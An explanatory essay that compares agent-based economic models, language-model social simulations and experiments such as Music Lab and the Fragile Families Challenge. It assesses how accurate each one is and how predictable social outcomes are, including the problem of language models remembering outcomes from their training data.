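Di Domenico and colleagues rebuilt the model for Austria, adapted it to Italy, and varied the number of agents. In the smallest Austrian version, each agent stood for 100,000 people or firms, which left only a few agents in each part of the economy. The largest had one agent for each person and firm.

The number of agents made no difference to accuracy. Across versions of different sizes, the error in forecasting Austrian output one year ahead ranged from 2% above that of an AR(1) model to 3% below it, and the full-scale version was not the most accurate.

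The agents are too similar for their number to matter. They all share one forecast of growth and inflation, firms in the same industry use the same production method, and all households spend the same share of their expected income. Buyers can also keep searching until they find a seller, so chance meetings rarely disrupt the economy. A thousand identical households spend a thousand times as much as one, so simulating them separately doesn't change the total. In effect, the researchers found that a very coarse-grained version of the model works as well as the detailed one.

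Italy was a harder test because its economy was more volatile. The model did not predict the slump during the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. Its forecasts soon returned to about the same average growth whatever the starting quarter. One quarter ahead, its error for output was 33 to 39% larger than that of an AR(1) model. Two to three years ahead, its error was 8 to 18% smaller, but for most versions that difference could easily be due to chance.

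Di Domenico and colleagues also tried different rules for the agents. When agents based their expectations on growth rates instead of the level of output, the error for Italian output fell by 29% one quarter ahead but rose by 52% three years ahead. Letting firms produce as much as customers had demanded last quarter, or follow the trend in that demand, made little difference. The researchers conclude that the model works mainly as a macroeconometric model, meaning a statistical model of national totals, and that the detail about individual firms and households adds only marginally to it. Their results support this conclusion and help explain why the simulation and the AR(1) model performed so similarly in Austria.

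### More varied agents in 38 countries

Wiese and colleagues made the agents more varied. Their version has a housing market, several banks that can fail, and households that differ in age, income, wealth and debt. Each agent represents 1,000 real ones. The team estimated seven free parameters for each of 38 countries using data up to early 2013, then made forecasts from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017.

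Their error for output was 38 to 63% smaller than that of an AR(1) model, depending on the horizon and the estimation method. The original Austrian model, which they ran for the same countries, did 3 to 12% worse than the AR(1) model. Their result is the best so far for an agent-based model of whole economies, and 38 countries provide much more evidence than one.

However, Wiese and colleagues scored individual runs, whereas Poledna and colleagues scored the average of 500 runs. Suppose growth is 2%, and half of a model's runs give 1% while the other half give 3%. The average is right, but every run is off by one percentage point. Scoring single runs therefore favours models whose runs vary little. If a model's runs are as variable as the real economy, the typical error of a single run is about 41% larger than that of the average. A model with almost no variation avoids this penalty, so it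 can look nearly 30% better without having a better central forecast. The reported gains are larger than that, which suggests that some of the improvement is real, but we can't tell how much without scores for the averages.

Three of the seven estimated parameters are switches that let a firm respond to its own growth prospects, to demand for its own product and to its own costs. In all 38 countries, the version with the smallest error had all three switched off, so that firms relied on forecasts they shared with others. The improvement therefore did not come from giving each firm its own view of the future.

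### An economy that evolves from one table

Jaraiz, by contrast, used very little data, starting his evolving economy from a single input–output table. He reports an average forecast error for Austria of 1.22 percentage points over nine years, but only 0.42 in five "normal" years, which he compares with the best official forecasts.

The second figure leaves out 2012 to 2015, when the debt crisis and its aftermath held back growth. The model predicted growth of about 2.5 to 3.2% in those years and missed by 2.2 percentage points on average, while the seven institutions' average forecast missed by only 0.6. Jaraiz writes that his model and the institutions failed by similar amounts in the crisis, but in 2013, the institutions' worst year, the model's error was twice theirs.

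Leaving out crisis years makes optimistic forecasts look more accurate. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2.5% growth every year, and the economy grows by 2.5% in four years and shrinks by 1.5% in the fifth. The average error is 0.8 percentage points over all five years, but zero if the fifth is left out. The forecaster has shown no skill, and nobody could have known in advance which year to leave out.

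Forecasting 2% growth every year gives an average error of 0.54 percentage points over Austria's five normal years. Forecasting 2.57% every year, which is the model's own average forecast, gives an error of 0.49 points. Varying the forecast from year to year, as the model did, reduced that error by only 0.07 points, in a sample of five years. The growth figures themselves are uncertain by more than that, since Jaraiz gives Austria's 2019 growth as 1.4% in one place and 1.8% in another because statistical sources differ.

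Over all nine years, the model did worse than the 2% baseline in each of the four countries studied at length. The baseline for Austria uses the growth figures from the table of official forecasts.

| Country | Average miss of Jaraiz's model | Average miss of always forecasting 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| Sweden | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| France | 4.47 | 0.78 |

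Jaraiz reports 2.76 points for France, but he leaves out the two worst years, in which the model forecast growth of almost 12% and then a fall of almost 10%.

He argues that the model's forecasts are conditional on there being no outside shocks, but he decides afterwards whether that condition held. He counts 2014 and 2015 as crisis years for Austria but normal years for Sweden. He finds a disturbance in every year for Germany, including refugee arrivals and new emissions tests for cars.

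The German forecasts were too high in all nine years. Jaraiz suspects that this is because the model assumes exports will hold up, but when he simulated Germany together with three trading partners, the average error fell only from 3.68 to 3.66 points. Forecasts for France, which depends less on trade, were also mostly too high. The model's rules are a more likely cause, since new firms keep appearing to fill any gap in demand.

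The model does better on the sizes of firms. In its simulated Austria, 87.6% of firms have fewer than ten employees, compared with 87.4% in reality, although Jaraiz did not adjust the model to match this figure. But it gives almost the same share for Germany, 88.3%, where the real figure is 82%, so the Austrian match may be partly luck.

### Forecasting Britain's lockdown slump

An AR(1) model is of little use for events with no precedent in its data. In May 2020 Anton Pichler, Farmer and colleagues published a forecast of how the first lockdown would affect Britain's economy. They estimated how many people in each industry could still work and how much less customers would buy. They then simulated 55 industries day by day as some ran short of supplies and others lost customers.

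The team asked industry analysts which supplies each industry could not do without. A steelworks has to stop if it runs out of iron, but it can keep going for months without management consultants. If a model treats every input as essential, shortages spread much too far.

Pichler and colleagues forecast that output in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast of other institutions and financial firms was a fall of about 17%, and the Bank of England's scenario implied about 30%.

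The team published this numerical forecast before the outcome was known, and it had strong rivals. But it is only one success, and it came about halfway through the quarter, two months into the lockdown. Detailed knowledge of the links between industries helped the forecasters work out the consequences of a shock whose immediate effects they could largely observe. They did not have to predict the pandemic or the government's response.

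Jaraiz later simulated the pandemic's effect on Austria's economy, using the actual timetable of restrictions. Simulated output fell by 4.6% in the first year and grew by 13.5% in the second, whereas actual output fell by 6.6% and then grew by 4.6%. Even when the shock is known, a model can forecast badly if its rules make recovery too easy.

### What simulations add when they are no more accurate

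Di Domenico and colleagues ask why anyone should simulate millions of agents to match the accuracy of a much simpler model. One of their answers is that using several different models is safer than relying on one. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by less than 3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Agents that forecast with AR(1) models will probably make many of the same mistakes as an AR(1) model, so the benefit of averaging may be small.

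A stronger reason to use an agent-based model is that it forecasts each industry and makes the results add up to the national total. A government cannot tell from a forecast of 1% growth which industries will lose jobs. Poledna and colleagues tested industry forecasts on ten parts of the Austrian economy. The model's errors were 8 to 24% smaller than a VAR's for construction but nearly four times as large for real estate three years ahead, so the detail is useful only where someone has checked it.

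Simulations can also estimate the risk of a crisis by counting how many runs end in one, but only if the model contains whatever causes crises. The Austrian model's financial system is very simple. When Di Domenico and colleagues used the model to simulate 50 years, the bank's losses exceeded its capital in some runs, yet the economy kept growing. The model cannot produce a spiral of forced sales like the one in 2008, so a low count of banking crises would not show that the risk is low.

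Central banks have mainly been interested in conditional forecasts. Bank of England researchers helped build an agent-based model of the British housing market and used it to study limits on large mortgages. The Bank of Canada has published CANVAS, an extension of the Austrian model, and the Bank of Italy has supported BeforeIT.jl, a software version that others can use. A simulation with separate borrowers can show who would lose access to a mortgage under a new limit, which a model with one average household cannot. But the Lucas critique applies to the simulation's rules for borrowers and banks, and its results are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected policy.

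More realistic behaviour might make these answers more reliable, and some researchers now let language models make the agents' decisions. But the forecasts for 38 countries were most accurate when firms ignored their own circumstances, which is a reason for caution.

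## Simulated societies whose agents are language models

Farmer's simulated house sellers follow a schedule of price cuts that a modeller wrote. Since 2023, many researchers have instead let a language model play each agent. The model receives a description of a person or firm and its situation, and its reply becomes the agent's action. In an early example, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a virtual village, where they spread news, formed relationships and organised activities together. Later systems can run up to a million agents.

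Language models are attractive as agents mainly because the modeller does not have to foresee every situation. For example, a language model will immediately generate a seller's response to a tax on empty houses. But the Lucas critique still applies, because nobody knows whether real sellers would respond that way.

Language models also handle some simple tasks badly. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the rules of ten classic simulations with language models. Most still behaved much as before, but they matched the originals less closely when agents had to do exact arithmetic, such as drivers working out the gap to the car ahead.

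### From a firm's profile to a monthly index

SocioVerse2 is a platform for building such simulations. In one test, it estimates the purchasing managers' index (PMI) for American manufacturing shortly before publication. The real index comes from a monthly survey in which firms report whether their orders, production, employment, deliveries and inventories have improved, worsened or stayed the same. The score for each question is the percentage of firms that report an improvement plus half the percentage that report no change. If 30% report better orders and 50% report no change, the score for orders is 55. The PMI is the average of the five scores, and a figure above 50 means manufacturing is expanding.

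The simulation works as follows:

1. The system creates 300 imaginary firms whose industries, sizes and regions match official statistics. They differ in how much they depend on exports, interest rates and supplies.
2. Each month it collects the economic data and news that were public by the 21st, leaving out the PMI itself.
3. Equations update each firm's orders, production, employment, deliveries and inventories.
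4. A language model plays each firm's purchasing manager and answers the five survey questions.
5. The system weights the answers to match the real mix of firms and calculates the index.

Zhang and colleagues describe no contact between the firms, so this is closer to a simulated survey than a simulated economy. Their main forecast combines last month's published PMI with the change the simulation predicts. The table shows the results for the 32 months from November 2023 to June 2026. The average miss is in index points, and the last column shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall.

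| Method | Average miss | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated firms | 0.892 | 58.6% |
| Same figure as last month | 0.894 | No prediction |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 51.7% |
| Twin system with mechanical thresholds | 0.940 | 65.5% |

The simulation's average error was only 0.002 points smaller than the error from repeating last month's figure. Zhang and colleagues credit the simulated survey for this difference, but it is so small that it could easily be luck. The percentages for direction correspond to 17, 15 and 19 correct predictions out of 29, and coin tosses would get about 14 or 15 right. The twin system did best on this measure, so there is little sign that the language model helped.

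Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each reduced version on data from 2019 to 2021, using 165 firms. The errors are larger than in the main test, partly because these years include the start of the pandemic. The "level" column gives the average error when the system simulated the index itself, and the "change" column gives the average error when it simulated only the change from the previous month, as in the main forecast.

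| Version | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.868 | 1.948 |
| No rule to slow changes in the index | 5.905 | Not applicable |
| Firms have no memory of earlier months | 5.121 | 1.942 |
| Fixed rule instead of the language model's answers | 5.044 | 1.900 |
| No news | 4.877 | 1.953 |
| Same character for every firm | 4.697 | 1.957 |

Memory and the rule that slows changes helped the system simulate the level of the index. For the type of forecast in the main test, however, removing a component never changed the error by more than about 0.05 points, and replacing the language model with a fixed rule slightly reduced the error. Most of the main forecast's accuracy therefore seems to come from last month's published figure.

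### When the model has already read the answer

Zhang and colleagues reported those 32 months separately because their language model's training data end in October 2023. The training data of a model from 2023 probably include articles about 2015, so its "forecast" for that year may partly reproduce what those articles reported. Only periods after the training data end are out-of-sample. In the 22 months before the cutoff, the simulated firms missed the PMI by an average of 1.025 points, against 0.936 for the market consensus and 1.073 for repeating last month's figure.

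Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably solve the problem. One prompt in *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gives American growth, inflation and interest rates for spring 2005 and asks for the central bank's interest rate a year later, while forbidding the use of any other knowledge from after May 2002. One model answered 5%, which was exactly right.

That could be luck or memory. To find out, Eliseev and Seleznev give a model the same figures but tell it the date is far in the future. If the model uses only the figures, its forecasts should stay about the same, but every model they tested failed this check.

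A language model can remember an outcome without using that memory in its forecast, and the tests in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguish the two. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) looked for both. They named a quarter and asked language models whether American growth had been above 2%. Even a small model whose training data end in 2011 gave strong later quarters a higher score than weak ones about 60% of the time, apparently from general associations with dates. Six of seven modern models clearly outscored a set of models that could not have learned the answers, so they seem to remember which years had strong growth.

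But Arunkumar and colleagues could not tell whether this memory improved forecasts of growth. Its apparent effect was a few per cent of the forecast error. With only 50 quarters of data, their test could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 9 to 13%. This memory makes results from before the cutoff hard to trust, but they may not be inflated.

The consumer-confidence test in SocioVerse2 has this problem. Simulated households answer the official survey questions each month, and their answers form an index. Between January 2020 and March 2026, the average error for the United States was 3.45 points, lower than for any of 12 baselines. However, all of these months fall before the stated end of the language model's training data, and only three months of results come after it. For those three months, Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 2.74 points, against 3.53 for the best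 baseline, but a separate table of the system's published predictions implies an error of about 1.5. Three months would be too few to judge the system even if the two figures for its error agreed.

*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version called ConsumerSim. Each simulated household compares two undated summaries of the economy and the news, 30 days apart, and chooses the one that gives more reason for optimism. Most households keep their old opinion, and the rest move the consumer confidence index up or down from last month's published figure.

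From 2023 to September 2026, ConsumerSim's typical error for the United States was 3.99 points, compared with 4.03 for the best standard time-series model. Only about two of these 45 months are new to the language model, because its training data seem to run until about July 2026. Lin and colleagues call the whole period out-of-sample because they tuned the system on earlier years. When given dates, the model reproduced past values of the index from memory with a typical error of 0.09 points. With the dates removed, it could still identify the exact month from the summary 81% of the time.

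Lin and colleagues argue that ConsumerSim nevertheless does not use these memories. ConsumerSim beat the forecast of no change only in months whose index value the language model could not closely recall. That is good evidence that it wasn't copying remembered values. But a model that cannot recall the index for March 2020 may still have learned that millions of people lost their jobs the following month.

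The safest solution is to record forecasts before the outcome exists, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with official economic figures. This is slow, since three years of monthly forecasts provide only 36 results. If researchers meanwhile switch to a newer language model, they have to start again or assume the old results apply to the new one.

### Predicting individual people

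Tests on individuals produce much more data. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than psychologists' models did. Centaur's results do not show that agents using general-purpose models without this training are realistic. Rajan and Ruaño (2026) use such a model for the simulated depositors in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, and they caution that this makes it more important to check how the depositors behave.

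Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to a social survey. It matched about 69% of the answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers.

An economic forecaster must predict how people will change, which is harder. Lin and colleagues tested ConsumerSim on this by surveying 1,034 American adults in September, October and November 2026, after the language model's training data end. They published their analysis plan in advance. ConsumerSim received each person's first answers and circumstances, along with the news before each later survey, and predicted how that person's confidence in the economy would change over eight weeks.

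ConsumerSim predicted differences between groups well. For example, Democrats became more confident relative to Republicans after winning control of Congress in the November elections, while shareholders became less confident relative to non-shareholders. Across 14 such comparisons, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the three comparisons involving political parties. However, it predicted that the gap between Democrats and Republicans would shift by 18.3 points, and the actual shift was only 11.2. A simulation that exaggerates party differences could make a country look more divided than it is.

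After Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's starting points, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in individuals was only 0.089, so the predictions explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. They were better than chance but of little use for any particular person.

A more general failure is that simulated people are too alike. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that language-model agents closely reproduced the size of the main effects in an experiment (a correlation of 0.915), but that their responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes this as a tendency to act like an "average persona".

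This may matter little if the researcher only wants to predict a national total. When Lin and colleagues removed the details that made households react differently, ConsumerSim's error in a set of eventful months rose only from 3.84 to 3.85 points, and about 200 households were enough for full accuracy. In Di Domenico and colleagues' simulated Austria, adding agents did not improve the forecasts either. But removing the household details made ConsumerSim much worse at predicting which groups would change their minds.

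### When the agents interact

Too little variation among agents can cause larger errors when the agents respond to one another. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, and each withdraws their money once a certain number of others have done so. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first depositor's withdrawal prompts the second, and so on until everyone has withdrawn. The average threshold is 49.5. If a language model gives every depositor a threshold close to that average, nobody withdraws, so the simulation misses the bank run even though its average threshold is about right.

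Adding more agents does not remove errors they share. Independent mistakes about a bank's health would largely cancel out, as with the shoppers who decide alone, but 10,000 copies of one language model may all err in the same direction. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes how interaction can make such errors grow, as in a panic, or pull all the agents towards the model's default opinion. Either result may look like plausible social behaviour.

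*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with people in an experiment where players could see how their neighbours had behaved. Cooperation in the simulated group fell early on and then levelled off, as it did among the people, but the individual agents did not behave like the real individuals. A correct group result is therefore weak evidence that the agents are realistic or that the simulation would still work under different rules.

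Zhang and colleagues' simulation of Chicago tests interaction in more detail. They started with the city's 2010 population, moved some households, and let a language model decide where 19,235 simulated households would live. Each move changed the neighbourhood that other households saw. The researchers then checked whether the real pattern of segregation returned. They measured segregation between two groups as the share of either group that would have to move for both to be evenly spread.

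For Black and White residents, this share rose from 72% to 78% in the simulation, about halfway to the census figure of 84%. One hand-written rule reached 84%, but it produced too much segregation between Asian and White residents, which the language model matched almost exactly. When the researchers removed race from the prompt, segregation between Black and White residents fell instead of rising. These results are fairly good evidence that interacting agents can reproduce a real pattern. But the simulation did not forecast how Chicago would change, because the households were returning to a pattern that already existed and the researchers had based the households' preferences on published studies.

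Rajan and Ruaño used language models to simulate the kind of bank run that Merton described, with social media in place of the queue. Each depositor sees information about the bank and other people's posts, then decides whether to withdraw and whether to post. More connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. Panic spread between banks much more easily once the share of information passing between them reached about 10%.

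In a scenario based on March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, the simulation reproduced the order in which the banks failed. This is a modest success, since a random ranking of the scenario's three banks would be right one time in six. Rajan and Ruaño say their model is not a calibrated forecast. The 10% figure is therefore a reason to measure how much depositors at different banks influence one another, but regulators shouldn't use it as a warning threshold.

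*Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated unrest in imperial China as the Grand Canal decayed. Towns along the canal had a simulated rebellion rate of 0.54, which is 125% higher than the rate of 0.24 elsewhere. The historical study it was replicating had found a 117% increase. The close match is partly luck, because the two rates have margins of 0.12 and 0.13 respectively. Within those margins, the canal towns' rate could be anywhere from 14% to 500% higher.

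Wei and colleagues also knew the result they hoped to reproduce. In Eco3S's automatic mode, language models design a simulation, compare its results with the expected trends, and revise it until the results look plausible, usually within five rounds. This may help researchers find a possible explanation for a past event. But a simulation revised until it gives the expected answer has not passed an out-of-sample test, even if its language model has never read about the outcome.

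## Experiments that measure how predictable social outcomes are

A researcher can rerun a simulated society many times, but real history happens only once, so it is hard to tell why a forecast failed. If record companies don't foresee that a song will be a hit, they may have known too little about the song and its audience. Or the song may have been lucky, and a different one would have succeeded if the same year were repeated. Better data would improve the forecast only in the first case. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to compare several copies of the same society.

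### Copies of a music market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online experiment, known as Music Lab, that created such copies. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine separate "worlds" with the same songs, all starting with no downloads. In one world, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Random assignment meant the audiences had much the same tastes, so differences between the eight worlds could not come from the songs or the type of listener.

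Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the experiment twice, with different people. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who could see the download counts got a single list with the most popular song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated each song's market share (its share of all downloads) in each world and averaged the differences between all pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third has an average difference of 6 percentage points. The overall measure is the average for all 48 songs. Two groups of listeners will differ a little even without influence, so for comparison the researchers split the world without download counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves.

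They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient,

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / 2*S*,

where *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ are the market shares of two songs and *S* is the number of songs. *G* is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one song out of many gets all the downloads. With only two songs, shares of 60% and 40% give 0.1, and shares of 90% and 10% give 0.4.

In both experiments, the songs' market shares were more unequal in all eight worlds with download counts than in the world without them. The shares also differed more from world to world. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, though part of the increase may have come from people trying the songs at the top of a list first.

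Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who could not see the counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example in *The New York Times* of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

The explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early success attracts further success. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads. After 1,000 more downloads, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If listeners ignored one another, the share would almost certainly be between 45 and 55%. A forecaster who waits can do much better, because after the first 100 downloads the final share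 will usually be within 10 percentage points of the current one.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that this unpredictability is inherent, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. That is slightly too strong, because someone who knew when each teenager would arrive, and what each would choose in every situation, could in theory calculate the winner. But no record company can know that. Music Lab therefore shows a limit in the world for anyone forecasting from the songs and the audience's general tastes, however well they know both.

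The researchers expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people also see advertising, read reviews and talk to friends. This does not necessarily make real hits less predictable, because a company that buys enough advertising may be able to choose which song gets the early lead.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, a controlled version of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. However, the market as a whole did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

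A forecaster could have made the pattern prediction that visible download counts would make the Music Lab market more unequal. That prediction would have been correct in all eight worlds of both experiments, even though nobody could have predicted which songs would win.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how predictable people's lives are by asking many researchers to predict the same outcomes from the same data, since nobody can rerun a childhood to see whether it turns out differently. If one team fails, it may have used the wrong method, but that explanation is less likely when all of them fail.

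The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, visited homes, and tested the children's vocabulary and reading. Social scientists had already used the results in more than 750 articles.

Participants in the Challenge received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest:

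- the child's average school grade
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as being unable to afford food or a doctor
- eviction from the family's home
- the main caregiver losing a job
- the main caregiver taking part in job training

In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The organisers scored them with *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for:

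*R*² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always predicting the average).

The table gives an invented example with four children whose average grade is 3.0.

| Child | Actual grade | Squared error of predicting 3.0 | Model's prediction | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 0.64 |
| Cara | 3.5 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.49 |
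| Dan | 4.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| Total | | 2.50 | | 1.98 |

Here *R*² is 1 − 1.98/2.50, or about 0.21. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average scores 0. This model correctly predicts that Dan will do better than Ann but wrongly predicts that Ben will do better than Cara.

The best models in the Challenge had an *R*² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, an *R*² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if one had predicted the average for everyone. For an *R*² of 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller.

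The best models were also only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This regression beat many of the teams that used machine learning. Some models fit the families they had learned from almost perfectly but scored close to zero on the others.

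The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different sets of predictions for an outcome were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Averaging the teams' predictions helped little because they made the same mistakes about the same families.

A prediction with a low *R*² can still be useful, particularly for rare events. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction, the other half have a 10% risk, and a model gives every family's risk exactly. Its *R*² is only about 0.03, because it does not identify which of the high-risk families will be evicted. But a charity could use it to direct help to the families whose risk is five times as high.

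A low *R*² for individuals also doesn't mean that totals are unpredictable. As with the shoppers who decide alone, separate chance events largely cancel out across thousands of families, unless something like a recession raises everyone's risk at once. So although the Challenge is strong evidence against confident predictions about particular children, it is weak evidence about whether economists can forecast national output.

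### Luck, missing facts and too few families

In an article by Princeton University (2020), the sociologist Sara McLanahan, who had helped run the study since it began, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. We cannot tell from the scores alone which is true. About 73% of all possible entries in the data were blank, often because a question did not apply to a family or because someone had missed an interview. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. Children reported their own grades, and a model cannot predict their mistakes in remembering them.

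For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families about the children's lives. They chose many of the children because their grades were far above or below the best model's prediction.

They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

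Irreducible error arises because children with identical data can have different outcomes. Learning error arises because the model's prediction differs from the true average for such children. Suppose half of the children with a certain set of answers get a grade of 2.0 and the other half get 4.0. The best possible prediction is 3.0, which has an irreducible expected squared error of 1. If the model predicts 3.3, it adds a learning error of 0.3², or 0.09, for a total of 1.09.

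The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error, one of which is events that happen after the data end. Lundberg and colleagues describe a girl they call Bella, who had a happy childhood. After she was nine, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and spent one term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. It recovered once his mother made him work upstairs.

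Prediction errors also come from facts that the study could have recorded but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. Her GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

The remaining source of prediction error is imprecise measurement. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. That answer didn't capture that they fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted a grade of 2.71, but her actual grade was 1.25.

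The term "irreducible" is therefore misleading about whether the world itself is unpredictable, because a better survey could have recorded Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) similarly objects that a fixed division into reducible and irreducible error overlooks how new data and methods keep removing error. Only events such as the death of Bella's father come close to being unpredictable in themselves, and only for someone forecasting years ahead. A forecaster who could update the prediction when Bella was 14 would have known about the death.

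Such stories can also mislead, because people can usually find a reason for an outcome once they know it. Other children lose a parent and still do well at school. To reduce this problem, Lundberg and colleagues had an interviewer who didn't know the child's grade lead each conversation. But interviews with 40 specially chosen families cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source.

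Recording more facts about each family might not improve the predictions, because a model with more variables needs more families to learn how each variable relates to the outcome. Even if an expert could narrow the 12,942 variables down to 1,000, a regression that included each variable and every pair of variables would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from only 2,121 children with known grades. Extra variables could reduce irreducible error, but they would also make learning harder. Adding families would reduce only the learning error.

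In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik doubted that "some magical 13,001st variable" would make a huge difference, since going from four variables to thousands had helped so little. He was less sure whether data on more families would help, and did not know what would be possible with a million times as many.

Some later studies suggest that the low scores were not unique to the Challenge. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extended the test from six outcomes to hundreds and again found that machine learning improved little on a simple procedure. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) is more informative about Salganik's question, because a full-population register covers far more people than any survey. Its result suggests that a shortage of cases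 is not the only obstacle, at least for births.

Other outcomes may be easier to predict. In 2023, Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on Danish registers covering about six million people, and it predicted early deaths better than the simpler methods they tested. Lundberg and colleagues also expect better results over very short periods, or when an outcome changes little from one measurement to the next. Each of these studies measures how well researchers can predict an outcome from particular data over a particular period, so a low score shows a limit of the data and methods. If better data and methods repeatedly fail to raise the score, evidence gradually builds that the outcome itself can't be predicted more accurately.

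### How far a post will spread

Social media provides far more data than any survey, and the outcomes are easy to count. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict the size of Twitter cascades, which is the number of people who repost a link after someone first shares it. They used 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and made predictions for the last week.

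The link's content was a poor predictor. Models that used its subject, its source and even its earlier success had an *R*² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised this to almost 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted the user's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. More variables added almost nothing, and the user's past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the variables together.

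These scores are for forecasts made before the tweet appeared. Many papers report better results because their models use a post's performance in its early hours to predict the rest, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". Cumulative advantage makes this easier, just as a song's first 100 downloads are a good guide to its final share. Peeking is useful to an advertiser who can still change a campaign, but it doesn't help anyone write a popular post.

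Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the unexplained variation is luck, since adding other variables to past success improved predictions so little. That argument is not conclusive, because all of their variables may miss the same important fact, and they accept that better variables might be found.

Martin and colleagues therefore simulated a network of 7 million users in which they could know everything that affected a post's spread except chance. Each post had a fixed infectiousness, defined as the average number of further people each sharer would pass it to. They ran 8 billion cascades, including 1,000 for each combination of starting user and infectiousness. As in Music Lab, differences between these repeated runs could come only from chance.

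When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the starting user and the infectiousness could reach an *R*² of 0.93. When infectiousness varied by just 15% between posts, the best possible score fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew how infectious each post was. The score fell because variation produces some highly infectious posts, which are much harder to predict. In the simplest model of this kind, a post that each sharer passes to 0.2 others on average reaches 1.25 people, with a typical deviation of about 0.6. If each sharer passes it to 0.9 others, it reaches 10 people on average, with a typical deviation of 30.

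The forecaster's knowledge also had to be accurate. In another set of runs, increasing the error in the estimated infectiousness from 20% to 30% reduced the score from 0.8 to below 0.6.

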